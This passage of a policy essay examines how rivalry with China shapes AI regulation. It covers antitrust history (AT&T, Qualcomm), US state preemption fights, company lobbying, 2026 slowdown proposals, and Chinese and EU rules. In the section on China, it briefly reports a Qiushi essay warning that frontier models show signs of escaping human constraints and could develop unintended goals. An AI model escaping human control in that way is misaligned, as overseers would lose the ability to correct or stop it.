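Outside researchers have even less direct power over a company than its employees, because they cannot threaten to resign, but they can sometimes withhold their cooperation. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory for military AI with a weapons company. They refused to visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it. They called off the boycott within days, after the university's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons. A company with thousands of its own researchers depends less on outside academics than a university does.

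On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing "to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Some signatories, such as Guillaume Verdon, want AI to develop as fast as possible and disagree with the others about most things.

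*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three charges: that Anthropic promotes self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic was trying to make safety something companies compete on, and that it remained true to its original vision. The two sides disagree about strategy. If a cautious company at the front can raise standards for everyone, it may do more good by staying there. The critics think that staying there speeds up the race and gives the company a reason to relax its own rules.

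The statement had no visible effect on the share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the public offering raised more than $81 billion, a record, and that the statement had passed 1,000 signatures by 24 November. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the first day of trading, when the company's market value closed at about $1.76 trillion. By 28 November, its value had fallen towards $1 trillion. The statement probably did not cause the fall, because investors had bought heavily when it was newest and had many other reasons to sell.

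An effect on hiring is more plausible. Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from people worried about AI safety, and some prominent members of that community now regard the company as a threat. If good candidates started to refuse its offers, its managers would have a reason to listen. Three weeks is too short to tell whether hiring has been affected.

### Whether influence has fallen

Leung's forecast looks right about contracts. Employees have not forced a leading American AI company out of a major defence contract since Maven, and Google has dismissed employees who used disruptive methods. But how far employees' power has fallen depends on how much they had to begin with. Amazon and Microsoft refused similar demands the same year Google gave way, so Maven may have been an exception, as Leung suspected. The 2026 amendment shows that staff can still affect the terms of a deal when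 customers are angry about the same thing.

Employees have clearly turned more of their effort towards public policy. Their influence there is harder to establish, because several chief executives also supported the employees' most popular demand. A law that staff wanted and their employers opposed would be a better test. In such a dispute, employees can tell legislators what happens inside the companies, an advantage they lack in a dispute over a contract. California's 2025 law protects some employees who do this.

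## Rivalry as a reason to regulate less

Most binding safety duties on American AI developers, including protections for employees who raise concerns, come from state law. The Trump administration spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to override such laws, arguing that they could make the United States lose its lead over China. A government that fears a rival may free its companies from rules to help them win. This is the biggest problem for Leung's argument, because she expected rivalry to make governments restrict companies. Since at least the 1950s, American defence officials have used similar reasoning to protect companies from other parts of the government.

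### AT&T and the Defense Department

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, for monopolising telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, the subsidiary that made the equipment. But the armed forces had come to depend on AT&T. According to the website History of Computer Communications, it was building missiles and managing the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratories, and was about to receive a major contract for SAGE, a computerised air defence system.

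AT&T used this dependence to defend itself, as Judge Harold Greene (1982) recounts in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of its research laboratories asked the Defense Secretary to help suspend the case until the war ended, but the Attorney General refused. In June 1953, President Eisenhower's new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, told AT&T's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to the counsel's memorandum. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson then sent Brownell a letter, written by AT&T, warning that separating Western Electric from the company would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

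Under the settlement of 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric. It had to license its patents to anyone who applied and stay out of businesses other than regulated communications, which ruled out computers. Defence was one reason for these mild terms. Another was that the telephone regulator had told the Justice Department it saw no need for AT&T to sell Western Electric, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, a history of the litigation.

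A rule that limits a leading company does not necessarily weaken the country. The patent licences restricted AT&T, but they seem to have helped the country. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) found that they led to a lasting increase in innovation by other companies, though only outside telecommunications, which AT&T still dominated.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, this time to break up the whole system. When the trial began in 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the case, and his department argued in a study that a break-up would harm national security. Commerce officials added that the country needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan. A task force from several departments formally recommended that President Reagan drop the case.

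This time the plea failed. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, believed in the case. The Federal Judicial Center says that the Attorney General backed him mainly because other departments had intruded on his department. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the Defense Department's study less weight because it found that the department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts and had not properly checked them. But the court also found that the department had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without the company's help. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence that a company has planted an idea, since officials may borrow its arguments for something they already believe.

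In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. It kept Western Electric and gained the right to sell computers. The Defense Department had called for keeping the monopoly, but the government dealt with at least part of its concern through one clause in the settlement, which required the new local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

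### Qualcomm and the 5G race

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, sued the chip designer Qualcomm in 2017. In May 2019 a federal judge ruled that the company had abused its power over modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks. She ordered it to renegotiate its patent licences with customers around the world.

Two months later the Justice Department took Qualcomm's side against the FTC. Its *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019) argued that the judge had misread antitrust law, and it attached sworn statements from Defense and Energy officials. Ellen Lord, an Under Secretary of Defense, said that lower licence revenue would reduce Qualcomm's research and weaken its influence over the technical standards for 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. She said Huawei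 and other Chinese companies would then fill the gap, which could make spying easier. Her department did not mind which American company led, she added, but no other could replace Qualcomm in the short term.

In March 2018 President Trump blocked a hostile foreign takeover of Qualcomm for much the same reasons. Fear of China therefore led the government to restrict who could own the company and to oppose limits on how it did business.

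The FTC replied that the public interest favoured enforcing the order. In August 2019 the Ninth Circuit suspended the main disputed parts in *FTC v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2019), observing that "the government itself is divided" about the public interest. The judges mentioned the security claims, but they also had serious doubts about the FTC's legal case. A year later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Inc* (2020), a different panel threw out the trial court's whole ruling on ordinary antitrust grounds, explaining that the law does not forbid "hypercompetitive" behaviour. The security argument may have helped Qualcomm get temporary relief, but it does not explain the final victory.

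### Deregulation in 2025

At an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July under the title "Winning the Race", called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Agencies were to look for federal rules that held AI back, review FTC investigations begun under President Biden, and consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend money on AI. The same plan proposed location checks on advanced chips to catch smugglers, new export controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and tests of frontier models for security risks.

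The policy called for fewer rules at home and tighter ones abroad, but that same month the administration had agreed to let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China. Phenomenal World attributes the contradiction to a split inside the White House between security officials, who wanted to keep the chips from China, and officials from Silicon Valley, who regarded export controls as lost earnings.

Congress was less willing to deregulate. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China win. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but then withdrew her support because she feared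 it would still block laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

That margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. But concerns about children and the powers of the states had still outweighed the argument about China, even though hardly any senator doubts that China is a rival.

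### Federal override in December 2026

Supporters of an override kept trying:

| Attempt | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban in the budget bill | May–July 2025 | Senate removed it |
| New attempt in Congress | November 2025 | Failed |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
| White House legislative framework | March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress |
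| FTC policy statement | July 2026 | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft in June 2026 | Before the House |

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). After Congress left the language out of the annual defence bill, President Trump issued an order on 11 December creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband funding. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

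A president can sue a state or attach conditions to some grants, but only Congress or the courts can displace a valid state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves. Many legislators seem to have agreed, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

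Colorado is the best example of a state that retreated from regulating AI. Its 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mostly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and the state had already delayed it.

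The most serious proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas include the main subjects of California's and New York's laws on frontier models. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

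In November Trahan proposed a large change, which she calls "floor preemption". Federal law would override only those state laws that protect people less than it does. Companies that want a single national rule would gain little from this. Someone, probably a judge, would also have to decide which of two quite different laws protects people more.

Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of the House. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) had already found in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate. But *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light rules. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states'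 AI safety laws.

### What the companies asked for

In early 2025 the White House invited public comments on its forthcoming plan, and the leading companies cited China to support very different requests.

| Company | Requests it linked to competition with China |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal relief from state laws; freedom to train on copyrighted works; more data centres |
| Meta | Freedom to publish model weights |
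| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls; government testing of models for security risks |

OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in US states and listed regulation by those states among China's advantages. On copyright, it warned that the AI race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use data that American ones could not. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about making biological weapons, and used this to argue for government testing of both American and foreign models.

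Phenomenal World notes that no major technology company asked at the time for China to have access to leading American chips. Within months, Nvidia successfully made that case to the President. These examples illustrate how companies use the argument, but they are weaker evidence of how often companies use it. Each company argued that competing with China required something it already wanted, although the testing Anthropic requested would also have burdened Anthropic.

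The companies also spent more to influence policy. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 companies lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI's lobbying budget rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

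A company's requests can also change quickly. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that the government license the most powerful models. In May 2025, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

### The autumn 2026 proposals

By the autumn of 2026 Altman was asking for limits again. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law to carry out the slowdown. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help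 build the next. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports them saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

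David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, and Vance had warned in Paris that large companies might ask for safety rules for their own benefit.

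There is a good case for this suspicion. Anthropic can pay for audits and resident evaluators much more easily than a start-up can. The leading companies also know the most about how to measure dangerous abilities, so they would probably have a large say in any threshold. OpenAI's yardstick, for example, came from its own chief scientist. If every leading company had to wait between models, each could spend less on computing without losing ground to the others, which is much the same thing members of a cartel want. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law unless the government protected it.

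The companies can reply that the burden of the new rules would fall mainly on them. Start-ups already can't afford the computing power to train a frontier model, so the rules would exclude few additional competitors. Amodei's law would also let officials stop his own company's training. And a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would need a rule that also bound its rivals.

A company might therefore make these proposals whether it is sincere or calculating. Its response to a specific bill that would cost it money is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law, but critics say it has also lobbied to weaken safety bills. OpenAI has changed positions since 2023, so legislators have reason to wait for its views on the text of an actual bill.

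Companies can also use their influence to prevent rules, as AT&T did with the letter it wrote for the Defense Secretary. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts mostly worried that it would lead to weak or no regulation, or to rules that favoured some goals over others. Companies' power to set the agenda came up in 15 of the interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. This was a small survey of opinions, but the concern about capture applies to both sides of the dispute. Sacks's charge would be more convincing if he applied it equally to the companies that lobbied against state laws.

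### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think the argument from rivalry is partly self-fulfilling. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned early on, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder, even if nobody was yet racing. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. Many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and demanded more of their own, but satellite photographs later showed that the Soviets had only a handful.

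Phenomenal World accuses business elites in both countries of stoking fears of "being left behind" and profiting from them. It also offers some evidence that the two countries behaved differently in 2025. Four American companies were spending a combined $320 billion that year, while all of China was expected to spend $98 billion on AI and President Xi was trying to cool investment. But China may have spent less because it had less money or fewer chips, so its lower spending is weak evidence that it was not trying to win.

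The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* accepts that advanced AI needs strong safeguards, but criticizes Anthropic for combining this view with the claim that the United States must keep a decisive lead over China. It argues that when American companies describe AI as more dangerous, they strengthen the case for denying it to China. Chinese officials will then tend to see American safety standards as a way to exclude their country, and both governments will bring their AI companies closer to the state.

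Supporters of competition reply that the rivalry would exist even if American politicians stopped talking about a race. China has restricted exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and researchers linked to its army have adapted an American model. The Cairo Review itself cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy centre, finds that arms-race rhetoric often outpaces the technology, but that both countries increasingly see AI as a zero-sum game.

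Even if the rivalry is real, safety rules may not have much effect on who wins. California's law on frontier models has applied throughout 2026, while American companies have released much stronger models and raised record sums. The law may still have held them back somewhat, but a large effect would probably have shown by now. China also requires companies to register many of their models with the state, so a country can regulate AI and still compete strongly. The argument from rivalry has more force against Amodei's own plan. If Chinese developers are only months behind, a compulsory wait of up to 90 days could use up a good part of the American lead, unless China agreed to something similar.

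### A narrower claim

These cases suggest a revised version of Leung's argument: rivalry tightens transfer rules and loosens conduct rules, unless officials come to see the technology itself as a danger. If we count antitrust orders as conduct rules, the record looks like this:

| Case | Transfer rules | Conduct rules | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1956 | Not at issue | Defence plea helped prevent a break-up | Good |
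| AT&T, 1982 | Not at issue | Break-up went ahead despite the plea | Poor |
| Qualcomm, 2018–20 | President blocked a foreign takeover | Justice and defence officials opposed a court order | Good |
| AI policy, 2025 | Plans for tighter controls, but renewed chip sales | White House cut federal rules; Congress kept state ones | Partial |
| Frontier models, 2026 | Brief controls on two models; limits on rented chips | Voluntary testing and audits | Good, through the exception |

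Nuclear power is another example. Congress created a state monopoly on nuclear technology in 1946 because it feared the bomb would spread, and relaxed it in 1954, partly to keep up with rivals.

The exception could make the claim impossible to refute, because anyone could explain a new conduct rule by saying that officials must have become alarmed. Applying it therefore requires separate evidence that officials were alarmed before the rule. Some exists for 2026, because officials openly worried about models' hacking abilities in the spring, before the President signed the order on early access in June. But their alarm had a limited effect on policy. The new conduct measures were voluntary, and in July the FTC was still proposing that federal law displaces some state AI laws. Officials now saw particular abilities as dangerous but still believed that rules in general help China.

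It is also unclear how much of the deregulation resulted from rivalry with China. The Trump administration has cut rules in many industries where China is hardly a competitor, so it might have opposed AI regulation anyway. The Qualcomm case is better evidence that rivalry had an effect, because the Defense and Energy Departments had no general mission to weaken antitrust law and gave detailed reasons connected with China.

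Rivalry also affects some parts of a government much more than others. Defence and trade officials asked for leniency in nearly all these cases, because they would be held responsible for a loss to a rival. Antitrust lawyers, senators and state legislators, who are responsible for other things, often refused.

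## The same pressures in China and Europe

American officials were able to resist deregulation because judges, senators and states have powers of their own. Chinese institutions have much less independence from the central government, while the European Union has strong courts and legislatures but no army. China and Europe therefore help test whether Leung's argument applies to states in general or mainly to the United States.

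### Chinese companies and the army

In July 2017 China's State Council, the central government's main executive body, published a national AI plan. The council set a target for the core AI industry to produce more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year by 2030, and called for AI laws, ethical rules and closer links between civilian and military research. That November the science ministry picked four companies to lead the work: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The Chinese government therefore relied on companies for AI from early on, as Leung assumes.

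Through its policy of military-civil fusion, the government hopes the armed forces will benefit from this civilian work. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, describe the army's shift towards what Chinese strategists call "intelligentized warfare". Kania and Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argued that the policy was more of an aspiration, though American officials have often talked as if it had already fused every Chinese company with the army. They also argued that Beijing adopted it because the army had trouble working with private business.

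Procurement records suggest that many private Chinese companies supply the military. *Harnessed Lightning* (CSET, 2021) examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and found that most suppliers were private technology companies founded since 2010. But public records leave out secret contracts, and they contain more information about specialist suppliers than about the famous developers. Reuters reported in 2025 that a senior American official had accused DeepSeek of helping China's army and intelligence services. But DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so an army unit can use the models without the company's help or knowledge.

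No leading Chinese AI company seems to have publicly refused military work the way Google did in 2018. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company that objected could not expect even the partial court protection that Anthropic received. We therefore can't tell whether these companies are willing to do military work or privately object to it. Leung's prediction that companies would split over defence work depends on their being able to refuse it.

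### The crackdown on technology companies

In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, a world record at the time. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba, had publicly criticised financial regulators ten days earlier. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). That July officials began a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York. The same month they banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. By the time the government eased the campaign in 2022, Chinese technology companies had lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

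The crackdown counts against the claim that rivalry loosens conduct rules. China's relations with the United States were worsening throughout, yet the government damaged some of the country's most successful companies. A partial defense of the claim is that the targets were mostly consumer businesses and the state kept supporting chips and AI. It is only partial because Alibaba was one of the four companies the science ministry had chosen to lead in AI.

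The government eased off when the economy slowed. In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, President Xi held a public meeting with technology executives, including Ma. Growth and rivalry probably both encouraged the reconciliation. But the original campaign is hard to understand without the Communist Party's wish to stop any company from becoming an independent centre of power, a motive missing from Leung's list of what a state wants.

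### Rules on what models may say

China's rules on AI also serve political control. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, identifies three important measures: rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, rules on synthetic images and audio in 2022, and draft rules on generative AI in 2023. Controlling information was a central goal of all three.

China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. They require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These duties are much heavier than anything in American federal law. The regulators' April draft would have gone further by making providers guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, which China's economic planning agency helped issue, only requires them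 to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempts models that a company does not offer to the public. Competition with ChatGPT seems to have led the government to weaken the rules but not abandon them.

*Technology as Statecraft* (Hu, Zhang and Galligan, 2025) introduces a study comparing policymakers in America, Europe and China. American policymakers worried most about falling behind in innovation, European ones about a lack of trust and Chinese ones about instability, but after 2024 all three softened their positions on regulation to favour innovation.

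In China the softening did not last, or at least did not cover everything. In April 2026 ten agencies issued measures on the ethical review of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, counts three more developments in July, on ethics, AI agents and human-like AI. Some of these requirements immediately led major platforms to suspend their role-play characters while they reviewed them, as IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports. The national legislature put a general AI law in its plans for both 2025 and 2026, but nobody had published an official draft when Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* appeared.

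### Public concern without elections

Chinese voters cannot remove the national government, so public concern must affect policy differently there, if it does so at all. Concern about AI also seems lower in China than in the United States. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and some respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster. Even so, a gap this large is evidence against the idea that public worry produces regulation, because China has stricter national rules than the United States.

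The Chinese government does respond to some complaints. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that censors left much criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. In an experiment reported in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent requests for help with a welfare benefit to 2,103 county governments. Officials were considerably more likely to answer if the writer hinted at collective action or at complaining to their superiors. The experiment was about welfare rather than technology, but it's good evidence that the threat of unrest or of trouble with superiors can put some of the same pressure on officials that elections do elsewhere.

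In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described how delivery platforms' algorithms set such short deadlines that riders broke traffic laws and had accidents. The article caused widespread anger, and China's 2021 rules on algorithms require platforms to protect workers whose work their algorithms schedule. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that journalists, academics and mid-level officials had done more to shape such rules than Xi and other top leaders had. But it traced the original impulse to the party's long-standing worry about online content, so the anger over the riders probably added a clause to rules that the government would have issued anyway.

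Complaints can also give the government a reason for controls it already wants. Several suicides had made online abuse a public issue before the internet regulator released a draft law against it in July 2026. According to Conventus Law, the draft would also make platforms monitor AI content and cooperate with the authorities, which goes well beyond online abuse.

### Keeping people, companies and models at home

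China has used export controls on AI since at least August 2020. When President Trump was trying to force the sale of TikTok, Beijing added content recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say in any deal.

China has tried to keep skilled people from taking their knowledge abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. American deemed-export rules have the same purpose, but they limit foreign engineers' access to technology rather than restricting travel. Companies can also move abroad, as Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, did when it relocated to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and China's commerce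 ministry announced a review of the deal the following month.

On 16 October 2026 the ministry went much further and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They were part of a list of 40 technologies that also covered biotechnology and solar power. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes some of the AI entries, and Xinhua, the state news agency, explains the exemptions.

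| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Export AI that writes and alters malicious software | Banned |
| Export "core" models trained on sensitive national data, or agents built for defence | Banned |
| Export "important" models, or AI that helps find software flaws | Licence |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Publish restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
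| Let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | No control |
| Export technology already in the public domain | No control |

The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies immediately, without waiting for the final list. The duty also applies when a foreign owner takes control of the technology, so a company in Manus's position would now have to register before a sale. Registration does not seem to have been a great burden. Six days after the notice, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

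The ministry called the revision routine and denied aiming it at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, says China considers the technologies vital to its competition with Washington. It also says that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could help with cyberattacks. Both explanations can be true. A government with no rivals would still worry about malicious software, but competition more easily explains the draft's restrictions on exporting AI chip designs and solar technology.

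In July officials had discussed stricter rules with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI that would limit foreigners' access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China, a research firm, described Beijing as trying to balance the competitiveness of its models against the security risk. The October draft leans towards competitiveness. Chinese models have won users abroad because they are cheap and often open, and the government would lose much of the resulting influence if it closed them. Even with automatic licences, the government gets a list of who is exporting what, and it could later tighten the procedure.

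These controls support Leung's view of rivalry more strongly than any of her own cases, since they come from a different government with a different legal system. They also suggest that a state adopts such controls once it has technology worth protecting, because it can't usefully restrict the export of something its rivals already make better. Chinese analysts told Global Times that China used to import most of its technology and now exports it as well, so it has more to protect.

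Companies can tell in advance whether the Chinese draft applies, which makes it better designed in that respect than the American order of June 2026. The American order treated using a model as an export, while Chinese officials ask whether the technology itself leaves the country. The Chinese approach does less to stop a foreigner from misusing a model online.

### A warning in the party's journal

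In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* under the name Qing Yuan (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who wrote Carnegie's studies of Chinese AI rules, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

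The warning had precedents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that a new official safety framework also warned that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". But it adds that Beijing had dismissed some Western warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. The Chinese government seems more willing to accept that the danger exists than to accept calls to slow down.

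The *Qiushi* essay has the same mixture. It complains that certain countries treat AI too much as a security matter and keep imposing export controls. A summary on *Qiushi*'s website calls for keeping AI under human control while leaving industry room to experiment, and for opposing the overuse of "national security". China had proposed its own export controls a month before the essay came out, partly on national security grounds.

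The *Qiushi* essay is not a regulation, and the party may have published it partly to influence foreign readers before negotiations. The two governments had set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September. Still, Chinese officials look to *Qiushi* to learn what they may safely say, so a regulator who wants stricter testing can now quote the essay. By 1 December Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thought that Chinese AI companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

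### Europe's rules and the military exception

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of broad conduct rules that did not come from security officials. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. It bans some practices, including social scoring and, with exceptions, reading emotions at work or in schools. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

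The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main legal reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to member states. A company that sells a targeting system to an army therefore has fewer duties under the Act than one that sells a hiring tool to a supermarket, although national and international law still apply. The Act still covers a general-purpose model that its developer sells to both military and civilian customers.

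Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, argued that this separation would not hold. Scholars had noticed that European governments were using regulation to provide security because private companies owned the necessary technology. Mügge added that security concerns also influence regulation, so that there is "more security in regulation". Officials who start to see AI as a source of danger or national power will give less weight to privacy, trade and competition in rules that were originally about them.

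He gives two examples. The Commission proposed banning most live facial recognition in public places, but made exceptions for the police. American strategists were also pressing Europe to give up its separate approach to AI and join an alliance against China. Such an alliance would strengthen cooperation with Washington but make Europe share less with everyone else. It would also weaken Europe's bargaining position, because the EU's influence rests on access to its large market and military strength would count for more.

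In 2022, Mügge called the outcome undecided. The police exceptions survived in the final AI Act, with conditions such as prior authorisation, but most of the Act is about product safety and individual rights. His argument therefore seems more accurate as a warning about particular clauses than as a description of the whole law. The exceptions also show that security concerns can loosen conduct rules when the police or the army want the technology, as well as tighten them in other cases.

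Concerns about competitiveness have weakened the Act more than concerns about security have. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as the French developer Mistral, but they mostly failed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and later still for AI in products such as machinery. It wanted to simplify the rules and help European companies compete, and technical standards were running late. The Parliament and the member states supported a delay.

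A delay is a much smaller retreat than President Trump's repeal of the federal reporting order. European voters probably explain some of the difference. In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2025, 84% of respondents thought AI at work needed careful management, but Americans had given a similar answer in 2018. Institutions probably matter more than opinions, because the European Parliament and a large majority of member states have to agree to change a regulation, while an American president can cancel an executive order in a day.

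### Models of one's own

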